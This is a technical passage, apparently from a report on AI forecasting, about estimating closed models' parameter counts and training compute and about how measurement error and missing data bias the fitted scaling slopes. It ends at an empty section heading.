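For closed models, the parameter count N is usually undisclosed along with the token count D, and several researchers have tried to estimate N from outside. One approach infers it from the model's price and speed. To generate a token, the processors must read the model's active parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, so a model with more active parameters is slower or more expensive to run.

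Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to GPT-4o, which OpenAI served at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. He compared this with a theoretical model of how fast and cheaply a provider could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He estimated that GPT-4o was around an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters, and warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost more, he guessed 400 billion. The estimates are also uncertain because they start from a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI never confirmed.

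Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, compared a simple version of the theory with two open models. The fastest provider served Llama 3 8B and 70B at speeds within a factor of two of the predicted maximums, and charged less than twice the cost of renting the processors. Even so, price is not proportional to size. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but the provider charged only 4.5 times as much for it.

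These estimates don't use benchmark scores, so they avoid the circularity described above. But they depend on guesses about profit margins, hardware and how many requests the provider handles at once. Differences in architecture add to the uncertainty. When Epoch AI timed responses to prompts of increasing length, the delay for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models curved upwards, while for Claude Sonnet 5 it rose almost in a straight line. A formula calibrated on one developer's models may therefore fail on another's.

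### Inferring parameter counts from model outputs

Another approach is to infer part of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns with its answers. In 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) showed that outsiders could recover a model's hidden dimension, the length of the vectors passed between its layers. The hidden dimension alone doesn't determine the parameter count, especially for a mixture-of-experts model, and providers have since restricted the outputs needed to recover it.

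Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, found that restrictive APIs can still reveal some information about a model's architecture. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their estimates of hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Given an accurate hidden dimension, they used response times to help estimate parameter counts, with an average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, the error was often more than 100%.

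Ellis and colleagues' method is attractive because it doesn't depend on how well the model performs, but it takes between 10^11 and 10^12 tokens of queries per model. At a dollar per million tokens, the median case would cost around $400,000. The team also hasn't tested the timing step across varied serving set-ups, and leading closed models are probably far larger than any in the test set.

### Inferring parameter counts from factual recall

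The recent methods that need the fewest resources test how much a model remembers. Earlier research suggests that a language model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows many obscure facts must be large. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy.

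Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval runs from about a third to three times the estimate.

Factual recall has a clear advantage over ordinary benchmarks because it is more stable over time. Among open models of the same size, Li found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two percentage points a month, while factual recall showed no detectable change. That rise is about 24 points a year, which at Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute equals the gain from a hundredfold increase. Some of the rise probably reflects more compute, since newer models of a given size often train on more tokens, but a curve calibrated on last year's models could still greatly overstate the compute of this year's.

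Factors other than size also affect the recall score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 51.1%. Refusals explain this gap better than size does, because Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor. The scores alone would imply that Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller. The method also made large errors on some models of known size. It estimated about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion.

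Parameter estimates for the largest closed models have been particularly unstable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran the first version of Li's study and found that its code treated negative scores as zero, contrary to Li's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion.

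In reply, Li listed results under different scoring rules and calibration sets, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. One rule explained 92% of the variation among open models and gave 8.3 trillion, while another explained 88% and gave 3.1 trillion. A good fit to open models is therefore weak evidence for the size of models beyond the calibration range, and Li had only two reference sizes above a trillion. The revised study drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5.

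Nikolić (2026) was more cautious in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. He estimated a model's size from how often it could supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, assuming that every developer's training data contains these texts to a similar extent. For 19 dense models, every held-out prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, he claimed only a lower bound on size. All 16 bounds were valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so a bound can't easily be converted into an estimate.

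These methods give very different results for GPT-4o. Erdil estimated about 200 billion parameters from price and speed, Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion, and the first version of Li's study gave 720 billion.

Some of the remaining error varies by developer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), another study of factual recall, found that size explained 79% of the variation in recall among 16 dense models, but that Llama models recalled more than their size would suggest, and Gemma and Qwen models less. A formula that ignores this will overestimate the size of Llama models and underestimate the size of Gemma and Qwen models.

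### From parameters to compute

Even a good estimate of N leaves C uncertain, because training compute depends on active parameters, while factual recall tracks total parameters much better. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters explained 41%. If GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with between a tenth and a thirtieth of its parameters active, Li's range of 1.5 to 15 trillion total parameters implies between 50 billion and 1.5 trillion active parameters.

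None of these methods recovers D, so the forecaster must still guess it. If N is within a factor of 3.2 and D within a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, the product of N and D is within a factor of about five. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the share of parameters that are active.

Estimates of N from price, speed or timing could be used in a scaling fit without circularity, provided the estimate of D doesn't come from the model's performance. Estimates from factual recall are riskier, especially when the benchmark in the fit also tests knowledge, as MMLU does. Published estimates often mix the two kinds of evidence. For example, Thompson uses price, capability and chip supply to estimate the figures on his website, LifeArchitect.AI, so they depend partly on performance.

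## How errors in token counts change the fitted slope

A wrong token count puts a model at the wrong position on the compute axis of a scaling plot. Random errors in the input of a regression make the fitted slope too small on average, an effect called attenuation. This happens even when the errors go in both directions and the fit includes many models.

### Why random errors flatten the line

Let X be a model's true log10 C and W its recorded value, which equals X plus an error U. Under the classical error model, U averages zero and is unrelated to the true compute or the score. If the score in logits is a + bX plus scatter, the expected least-squares slope is:

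cov(W, score) / var(W) = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = b × λ

The error is unrelated to the score, so it increases the variance of W without changing its covariance with the score. The attenuation factor λ is therefore less than 1. Overestimates are more common among the models with the highest recorded compute, so those models' scores look low for their compute. Underestimates make scores look high among the models with the lowest recorded compute, and together these effects flatten the fitted line. In a simulation in *Berkson Error* (2026), a statistics tutorial, the true slope was 0.8 and λ was 0.66. The formula predicts a slope of 0.53, and the fit gave 0.55.

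Applying this to language models requires knowing how widely their compute varies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports that, across 809 models, compute at the 95th percentile was 1,321 times that at the 5th. If log compute follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.95 in base-10 units. The table combines this spread with the 90% intervals behind Epoch AI's confidence labels.

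| 90% interval for recorded compute | Standard deviation of error (log10) | λ | Fitted slope if the true slope is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Each row assumes the same size of error for every model. In a mixed dataset, λ depends on the average error variance. If four-fifths of the models have token counts accurate to within a factor of 3 and the rest to within a factor of 31, λ is about 0.80, and the poorly measured fifth causes most of the bias in the fitted slope.

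The table also uses 0.95 as the true spread, but that figure comes from recorded compute, which already includes errors. If 0.95 is the recorded spread, the three values of λ fall to 0.91, 0.59 and 0.09. The last value would mean that nearly all the recorded differences in compute came from errors, so errors that large can't be typical of the dataset.

Collecting more models with the same kind of token-count error doesn't remove the bias in the fitted slope. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) notes that this bias would remain even with infinite data, and that it comes only from errors in the input. Random errors in benchmark scores, which are the output, add scatter but don't bias a linear slope.

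An error in a model's recorded compute changes the fitted slope more when the model is near either end of the compute range. For example, suppose five models are spaced a factor of ten apart in compute and lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.8. Recording the middle model's compute as ten times too high or too low changes the fitted slope to 0.74. The same error for the largest model changes the slope to 0.65 if the recorded compute is too high and 0.94 if it is too low. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that errors in measured loss are most damaging at the endpoints. This is a problem for fits to public models because the largest models often have the least certain compute.

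Attenuation matters most for extrapolation. Suppose models with average compute score 50% and the true slope is 0.8. A model with 100 times the average compute should score 83%, but a fitted slope of 0.57 predicts 76%. The lower prediction is right on average if the model's compute figure comes from the same noisy source as the data used for the fit, because a very high figure is probably an overestimate. The prediction is too low for a planned training run whose compute the forecaster knows.

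### How developer and date terms make attenuation worse

Researchers often add a constant to the fit for each developer or release period, so that differences in recipe don't distort the slope. Mertens and colleagues included both. The slope then depends only on the differences in compute that remain within developers and periods. These terms remove real variation in compute but leave the model-specific errors, so λ becomes:

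λ = var(X given the other terms) / (var(X given the other terms) + var(U))

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) discusses this general result. If developer and date terms account for half of the true variance in log compute, λ falls from 0.91 to 0.84 when errors are within a factor of 3, and from 0.71 to 0.55 when they are within a factor of 10.

Date terms can remove a lot of real variation because newer models usually use more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) warns that developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the top-scoring model's compute rose almost 5,000-fold from the first period to the last.

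Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.19. If their errors are mostly classical, the true slope is probably higher, and the compute multipliers they derive by dividing by the slope are too large. When they split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. Either noisier records for the larger models or a real slowdown would produce this pattern. For 16 models, they relied on estimates from the LifeArchitect.AI website. Their main conclusions held when they excluded those models, which had the least reliable records, but this doesn't correct for errors in the rest.

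### Errors that several models share

If every recorded value is wrong by the same factor, the points all move sideways together and the slope doesn't change. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this by distorting parameter counts in the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law. Multiplying every count by a constant changed A, which sets the size of the parameter term, but left its exponent α almost unchanged.

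Likewise, if a dataset lists half the true token count for every model in a family, the family's slope stays the same but its constant rises, which makes the family look twice as efficient as it is. In a fit without family constants, these shared errors differ between families and flatten the pooled line as other random errors do.

Whether family constants reduce attenuation depends on how much of the error is shared within families. Suppose half of the true variance in log compute is within families and the errors are within a factor of 10. A pooled fit has a λ of 0.71. Adding family constants lowers λ to 0.55 if every model's error is independent, but raises it to 0.83 if three-quarters of the error variance is shared within families. Developers often quote one token count for a whole family, so shared errors are probably common.

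Fine-tuned models that inherit a token count from the same base model also share any error in it. Mertens and colleagues found counts for 211 base models, which cover 770 models on the leaderboard they used, so those 770 models have at most 211 independent token counts. They clustered their standard errors by developer, which allows for related errors but doesn't remove any bias in the slope.

### When the truth scatters around the record

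Suppose a forecaster doesn't know the token counts of some 7-billion-parameter models and gives each of them the average for models of that size. The true values then scatter around the recorded one:

X = W + U, with U unrelated to W

This is called Berkson error. The US National Cancer Institute gives two common sources, assigning people the average for their group and using a value predicted by a regression. The covariance of W with the score is now b × var(W), so dividing by var(W) gives b, the true slope. The points scatter more widely around the line, so the estimated slope is less certain but not attenuated. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) explains that recorded values vary more than true values under classical error and less under Berkson error.

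Replacing a missing token count D with an average works in a fit on log compute only if the average is taken over log D. For two models trained on 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, that average corresponds to 3.9 trillion tokens, while the ordinary mean is 8 trillion. The errors must also be unrelated to the other variables in the fit, as *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) points out. If newer 7-billion-parameter models trained on more tokens than older ones, a single average will be too low for the new models and too high for the old, and a fit with date terms could have the wrong slope.

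Even a well-chosen average is an estimate. *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology* (2012) shows that predicted inputs have a Berkson-like error, because individual values differ from the prediction, and a classical-like error, because the prediction comes from limited data. A token-count formula fitted to a dozen models could have large errors of both kinds.

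It is hard to tell which kind of error dominates in published compute estimates. According to *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013), Hyslop and Imbens argued that people who know their information is uncertain often report an average over the plausible values, which leads to Berkson-type errors. A careful analyst's compute estimate may contain this kind of error. A typing mistake, or a dataset size entered as the number of tokens processed, is closer to classical error.

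The error in compute estimates based on hardware time could be either Berkson or classical. Suppose an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every training run. If developers fix the hardware time in advance, true compute scatters around the estimate, which is Berkson error. If they fix N and D instead, an inefficient run takes longer, so the estimate scatters around true compute, which is classical error. The values of λ in the table are therefore pessimistic for careful estimates.

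Berkson error does more harm when the fitted relationship is curved. If a forecaster fits a sigmoid to the scores instead of a line to their logits, scatter within a factor of 10 flattens a slope of 0.8 by about 4%. Estimates of curvature can be biased more. In simulations of radiation doses with both Berkson and classical errors, *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* found that most methods overestimated the curvature. Classical error alone tends to make a curve look straighter, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014). Errors in compute could therefore hide a slowdown in capability gains or exaggerate one.

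### Errors that grow with size or date

Some errors change steadily with model size. Suppose the records are right for the smallest models but leave out more of the later training stages as models get larger, until the largest models' compute is too low by a factor of 10. If true compute spans a factor of 10,000, recorded compute spans only a factor of 1,000. The same gain in scores then occurs over three powers of ten instead of four, so a true slope of 0.8 becomes 1.07.

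Overstating the largest models' compute lowers the fitted slope. Entering total instead of active parameters for mixture-of-experts models could make the largest appear to have 20 times their true compute. If the error grows steadily with size over the same range, the fitted slope falls to 0.60. Errors that grow with release date can have similar effects because newer models tend to be larger.

If s is the factor by which such errors stretch the true range of log compute, the fitted slope is b/s. With random errors as well, it is:

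b × s × var(X) / (s² × var(X) + var(U))

In the example with missing training stages, s is 0.75. Adding random errors within a factor of 3 to the token counts gives a fitted slope of 0.92, which is still too high, while errors within a factor of 10 give 0.62, which is too low.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same relationship when they stretched or compressed the range of parameter counts, with α changing almost exactly in proportion to 1/s. They also added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, which affects small models most. In those tests, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Omitting a fixed number of training tokens has a similar effect. If a dataset leaves out a final stage of 1 trillion tokens, its count is half the true D for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens but 93% for one trained on 15 trillion. This stretches the range of D and lowers the slope.

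Researchers who reanalyzed Hoffmann and colleagues' study concluded that its results are robust overall. Three ways of counting the same models' parameters differed by up to 15%, yet all gave an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. But the study's token counts and losses came from controlled runs, and estimates for public models are commonly off by a factor of 3 or 10, far more than 15%.

### Fits with separate slopes for parameters and tokens

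Some forecasters give log N and log D their own slopes. For open models, N is usually exact and D is the noisy input. Errors in D then affect both slopes, because part of the effect of tokens shows up as an effect of parameters:

fitted tokens slope = λ_D × b_D

fitted parameters slope = b_N + (1 − λ_D) × g × b_D

Here b_D and b_N are the true slopes, and g is the average increase in log D for each unit increase in log N. λ_D has the same formula as before, but uses the variation in log D among models with the same N. This variation can be much smaller than the total variation in compute, so the token slope is more vulnerable to errors in token counts than the slope of a fit on compute alone.

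For example, suppose both true slopes are 0.8, log N and log D each have a standard deviation of 0.55, and their correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation of log compute is then about 0.95, as in the earlier table.

| 90% interval for recorded D | Tokens slope | Parameters slope | Slope on compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
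| Within a factor of 10 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.57 |

In the last row, a tenfold increase in parameters appears to help more than three times as much as a tenfold increase in tokens, although the true effects are equal. A developer that relied on this fit would make its models too large and train them on too little data.

The problem is worse when N and D are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, errors within a factor of 3 are enough to give slopes of 0.32 for tokens and 1.23 for parameters. If developers instead trained their smaller models on more tokens, g would be negative and the parameter slope would be too low. For closed models, N is also uncertain, and Keogh and White note that errors in several inputs can bias a slope in any direction.

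### Correcting the slope

Statisticians have several ways to correct for errors in an input, but no published scaling-law study appears to use them. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues comes closest, but it measures how errors change a fit without correcting for them. Such corrections are also rare in biomedical research, where the problem is much better known, according to *mecor* (2021), which describes free software for making them in linear models.

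Regression calibration is the simplest. It replaces each recorded value with the best estimate of the true one:

calibrated value = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × recorded value

Regression calibration multiplies each recorded log10 C's distance from the average by λ. If the average is 24 and λ is 0.71, a recorded value of 26 becomes 25.4. This turns classical error into Berkson error, which leaves a linear slope unbiased. With one input, refitting on the calibrated values gives the same slope as dividing the original slope by λ, so 0.57 becomes 0.80. If the fit includes developer or date terms, the calibration must include them too.

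To estimate λ, a forecaster needs some models with known true compute, or two estimates per model with independent errors. Models such as Llama 2, which have both a published token count and published hardware time, could be used to check how well the two kinds of estimate agree. The main weakness of this check is that developers who publish both figures may not be typical of those who don't.

Regression calibration also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the scores, so it can't correct compute estimates derived from benchmarks. The corrected slope is less certain too, because dividing by 0.71 raises the standard error by about 40%, before allowing for uncertainty in λ.

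Simulation-extrapolation adds more error to the token counts to see how quickly the slope falls. In the example with errors within a factor of 10, the original slope is 0.57. Doubling the error variance lowers the slope to 0.44, and tripling the variance lowers it to 0.36. The forecaster then fits a curve to these results and extends it back to zero error. A quadratic curve gives 0.74, which is much closer to the true 0.80 but still too low, so the choice of curve matters. The method also works with almost any fitting procedure, including a sigmoid with a floor, and each model can have its own error size.

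*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that both methods can work without validation data if the error variance is assumed from earlier studies or expert judgement. Epoch AI's intervals could supply that variance, although its estimates may contain both classical and Berkson error.

A Bayesian analysis estimates each language model's true compute together with the slope. The forecaster must specify how scores depend on true compute, how recorded compute differs from it and, for classical errors, how true compute varies across language models. *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error* (2023) handles missing and noisy values in the same statistical model. This suits public-model data well, since they include exact token counts, rough estimates and missing entries. For a language model in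 the EU's top band, the forecaster could enter 10 trillion tokens as a lower limit on dataset size. But the estimated slope depends on the assumptions, especially when few language models have reliable counts.

For curved relationships, the best method is less clear. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* sets out a plan for a blinded comparison.

All these corrections can be badly wrong if the assumed error is too large. *Does adjustment for measurement error induce positive bias* (2009) warns that someone could reach almost any target slope by assuming enough error. For example, Mertens and colleagues have a slope of 0.79. If we treat 0.95 as the recorded spread and ignore their developer and date terms, the corrected slope is 0.87 assuming classical errors within a factor of 3, 1.34 for a factor of 10, and about 9 for a factor of 31. A forecaster without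 validation data should therefore report the slope under several plausible error sizes.

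## How leaving models out changes the fit

When a model has no token count, forecasters usually drop it and fit the curve to the rest, which is called a complete-case fit. They may do this without noticing, because the standard regression function in the statistics language R drops any row with a missing value by default. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reviewed 158 political science articles and found that about half dropped incomplete observations, while 7% described a statistical model for filling in the missing values. Dropping models can be harmless or can change the slope a lot, depending on why the values are missing.

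### Types of missing values

Statisticians sort missing values into three types. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, give standard definitions, which apply to token counts as follows:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Models with and without counts don't differ systematically | Someone accidentally deletes part of a spreadsheet |
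| Missing at random | Recorded variables explain any differences | Newer models lack counts more often, but among models from the same year disclosure is unrelated to the count |
| Missing not at random | Some differences depend on unrecorded values, which can include the missing count itself | Developers hide a count because it is unusually large, or because their data recipe is unusually good |

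Despite the name, values "missing at random" can follow a strong pattern, as long as the pattern depends only on recorded variables. A forecaster can rule out "missing completely at random" by comparing models that have token counts with models that don't. Telling "missing at random" from "missing not at random" would require the missing counts, so the forecaster has to rely on knowledge of how developers behave.

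### When a complete-case fit is unbiased

For most regressions, a complete-case fit is unbiased if, given the inputs, the chance that a model has complete data doesn't depend on its score. This can hold even when values are missing not at random. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) point out in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that whether an input is missing may depend on its own value, provided it doesn't also depend on the outcome.

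For example, suppose every developer that trains on more than 20 trillion tokens keeps the count secret, and nothing else affects disclosure. The fit then loses the models trained on the most data, but the remaining ones still scatter evenly around the true line. Filling in the hidden counts from the disclosed ones would distort the fit more than dropping the models, because the estimates would be too low.

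Multiple imputation is the most common alternative to dropping models. It fills each gap several times with random draws from a predicted distribution, fits the curve to each completed dataset and combines the results. Most imputation software assumes that values are missing at random, which biases the results in the 20-trillion-token example. Hughes and colleagues recommend using the outcome, here the benchmark score, to help predict the missing inputs. This differs from the circular practice of estimating compute from benchmark scores because random draws preserve the scatter around the line and combining the datasets preserves the uncertainty.

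When only one input has gaps, the incomplete rows contain very little information about that input's slope. A forecaster who fits scores against compute alone therefore loses little precision by dropping models with unknown compute. Imputation can be more useful for estimating developer or date effects, or when another recorded variable, such as hardware time, helps predict the missing value.

The curve must also have the right form. In the earlier example where the slope halves above 10^25 FLOP, a straight line fitted only to models below that point matches them perfectly but predicts 92% at 10^27 FLOP, where the true score is 83%.

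Dropping observations can also change what the right form is, as Lin and Liu show with a simulation. The outcome depends on a treatment whose true effect is 1, a variable X with three possible values, and a factor that nobody records. They hid X for a quarter of 20,000 observations in three different ways:

- When the gaps depended only on X, the complete-case estimates centred on 1. Multiple imputation averaged 1.057.
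- When the gaps also depended on the unrecorded factor, the complete-case estimate was too high. The average outcome among complete cases had risen by half a point at both ends of X's range, so a straight line in X no longer fitted. Giving each value of X its own constant solved the problem.
- When the gaps depended on the unrecorded factor and the treatment together, the estimated effect was 2 for two of the three values of X, and neither a more flexible fit nor weighting recovered the true effect.

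All three patterns count as missing not at random and hide the same share of the data, so a forecaster can't judge from either fact whether a complete-case fit is safe. With language models, the unrecorded factor could be data quality. If developers with very good data disclose less, especially for the largest models, the fitted slope for compute could be badly wrong.

### When the missing models are more efficient

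Suppose that efficient developers are the ones that keep their token counts secret. Let x be log10 of training compute in FLOP, minus 23, so that x = 0 is 10^23 FLOP and adding 1 to x multiplies compute by ten.

| Compute disclosed? | x | Logit | Score | Score predicted by the disclosed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | −1.0 | 27% | 27% |
| Yes | 1 | −0.2 | 45% | 45% |
| Yes | 2 | 0.6 | 65% | 65% |
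| No | 2 | 1.2 | 77% | 65% |
| No | 3 | 2.0 | 88% | 80% |

The three disclosed models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.8. That line underpredicts both undisclosed models by 0.6 logits, which is 12 percentage points for one and 8 for the other. At this slope, a 0.6-logit gap means the undisclosed models need 5.6 times less compute for the same score. If the forecaster learned their compute and fitted one line to all five models, the slope would be 1.01.

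Which slope is right depends on the question the forecaster wants to answer. The slope of 0.8 is the gain a developer would get from ten times the compute with its current recipe, and fitting all five models with a separate constant for each group would also give 0.8. The slope of 1.01 describes how scores differ among released models. It is higher because the developers that used the most compute also had better recipes.

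Predictions for a new model depend on who trains it. At x = 4, the disclosed line gives 90%, the pooled line gives 95%, and the line for the undisclosed, more efficient developers gives 94%. The pooled line is nearly right for the efficient developers at this point, but only because recipes and compute happened to improve together. Beyond x = 4, it rises increasingly far above their line because its slope includes a further recipe improvement for every tenfold increase in compute.

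In this example, disclosure depends on the score even among models with the same compute. At x = 2, the disclosed model scores 65% and the undisclosed one scores 77%. The complete-case fit is therefore a biased estimate of the average for all models, although its slope is correct for each group of developers.

### Dropping models because of their scores

Now suppose all the developers disclose their compute, but scores vary around the line. There are two models at each of x = 0, 1 and 2, one 0.5 logits above the disclosed line and one 0.5 below it. Their logits are −1.5 and −0.5 at x = 0, −0.7 and 0.3 at x = 1, and 0.1 and 1.1 at x = 2. A fit to all six gives a slope of 0.8.

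If a dataset leaves out every model with a logit below −0.6 (a score of about 35%), it loses the weaker model at x = 0 and the weaker one at x = 1. The remaining low-compute models are the ones that did well for their compute, so the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.53 and compute appears to matter a third less than it does. Dropping both models at x = 0 would also remove two points, but the slope would stay at 0.8 because that rule selects models by compute rather than by score.

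A cutoff at the top distorts the fit just as much. Leaving out models with logits above 0.2 (a score of about 55%) also gives 0.53, and applying both cutoffs gives 0.30.

Cutoffs like these are easy to introduce by accident. Developers may shelve a model that disappoints, which is a form of publication bias, and people submit models to leaderboards when they expect a respectable result. Missing benchmark scores have a similar effect if evaluators skip weak models. Forecasters also introduce cutoffs when they discard models near the guessing level as uninformative, or models near 100% as saturated. A safer approach is to choose a range of compute in which most models score between those limits and keep every model in that range, including any that score near the guessing level or 100%.

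Working in logits doesn't avoid the bias that leaving models out can cause. Hughes and colleagues note that logistic regression with a yes-or-no outcome gives an unbiased estimate of the odds ratio when missingness depends only on the outcome. But a straight line fitted to the logits of benchmark scores is an ordinary linear regression, so this exception doesn't apply.

### Which models have compute figures

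*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public data on 62 AI systems as of 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones, but there was too little public data to support a forecast. The audit checks which systems have an estimate of training compute and which have a time horizon from METR, a research organisation. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent completes half the time.

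| Data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample, but for none of the 35 open-weight systems. Although more than two-thirds of all systems have a compute estimate, only seven have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. A fit of time horizon against compute would therefore use only those seven systems, which are all closed and were released close together.

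Costa chose these systems partly because they had the records needed for the forecast, so the percentages don't describe all AI models. They probably overstate coverage, because every system in the sample has at least one of the two measurements, and many open-weight models outside it have no reliable token count.

The pattern shows that the values are not missing completely at random. Costa also considers the missingness "unlikely to be ignorable", because disclosure varies with the type of access, the developer and the date. A forecaster could in principle adjust for these variables, since they are recorded. Recent closed models may also have better data and training methods, as in the five-model example, but this is harder to adjust for because there are no recent closed models with known compute to check against. Mertens and colleagues likewise leave out many large proprietary models.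 They also leave out all reasoning models, because their data don't include the compute these models use to answer questions.

### Fitting the upper edge instead of the average

Another way to deal with an uneven collection of models is to estimate the best score that developers can reliably reach at each level of compute. The 98th-percentile curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted, which they call a capability boundary, does this. With z as log10 of the base model's pretraining compute, its formula is:

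q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

The floor is y0, the ceiling is y0 + L, and β can't be negative, so the curve never falls as compute rises. An ordinary least-squares fit would pull this curve towards the average. To keep it near the top, Zhang and colleagues used a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other:

loss(u) = (1/κ) × ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1) × u

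Here u is a model's score minus the curve, τ is 0.98, and κ is 50, which makes the loss smooth near zero. A model 10 percentage points above the curve adds about 0.098 to the loss, while a model 10 points below adds about 0.002. The first penalty is roughly 49 times the second, so the fit settles where about 49 models lie below the curve for each one above it. (A small extra penalty on the parameters keeps the calculation stable.)

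Zhang and colleagues avoided the maximum score because of outliers, which can be extreme. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to establish why. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of models tested, even if the models are no better on average, and some levels of compute have many more models than others.

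Most of the data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested thousands of open models in the same way. Its models were divided into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. The curve was then fitted to the models from each period and tested on those from the next. The table gives the attainable score at 10^24 FLOP from a single fit to all four periods.

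| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Fit to later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Too low at first |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Coverage within 2 points of target |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Coverage within 2 points of target |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Too low, as scores kept rising |
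| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Coverage within 2 points of target |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Coverage within 2 points of target |

Coverage is the share of later models that score at or below the curve, and the target is 98%. At 96% coverage, only two points below the target, twice as many models beat the curve as intended. Coverage is less useful for detecting curves that are too high. It can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that was far too high would miss the target by only two points.

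The pinball loss lightly penalises a curve that is too high. On later models, the loss was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a flat line that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did no better. Because the tests covered only overlapping ranges of compute, they don't show how well the curve extrapolates to larger models.

In mathematics, the attainable score at a fixed model size rose quickly. Using a related fit, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. The fit uses parameter counts rather than compute, so some of the gain may come from training on more tokens. The 54% in the table is based on old and new models together, so it probably understates what recent models can do.

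Post-training (instruction tuning and other later training) also matters much more for some benchmarks than others. Base models scored close to the upper edge for their compute on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following, so pretraining compute explains less of a finished model's performance there.

The choice of benchmarks and models affects the result too. On the previous version of the leaderboard, additional compute brought little or no gain by the third period on any benchmark except MMLU. In a smaller set of frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME mathematics competition did not.

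### Testing the upper edge on new models

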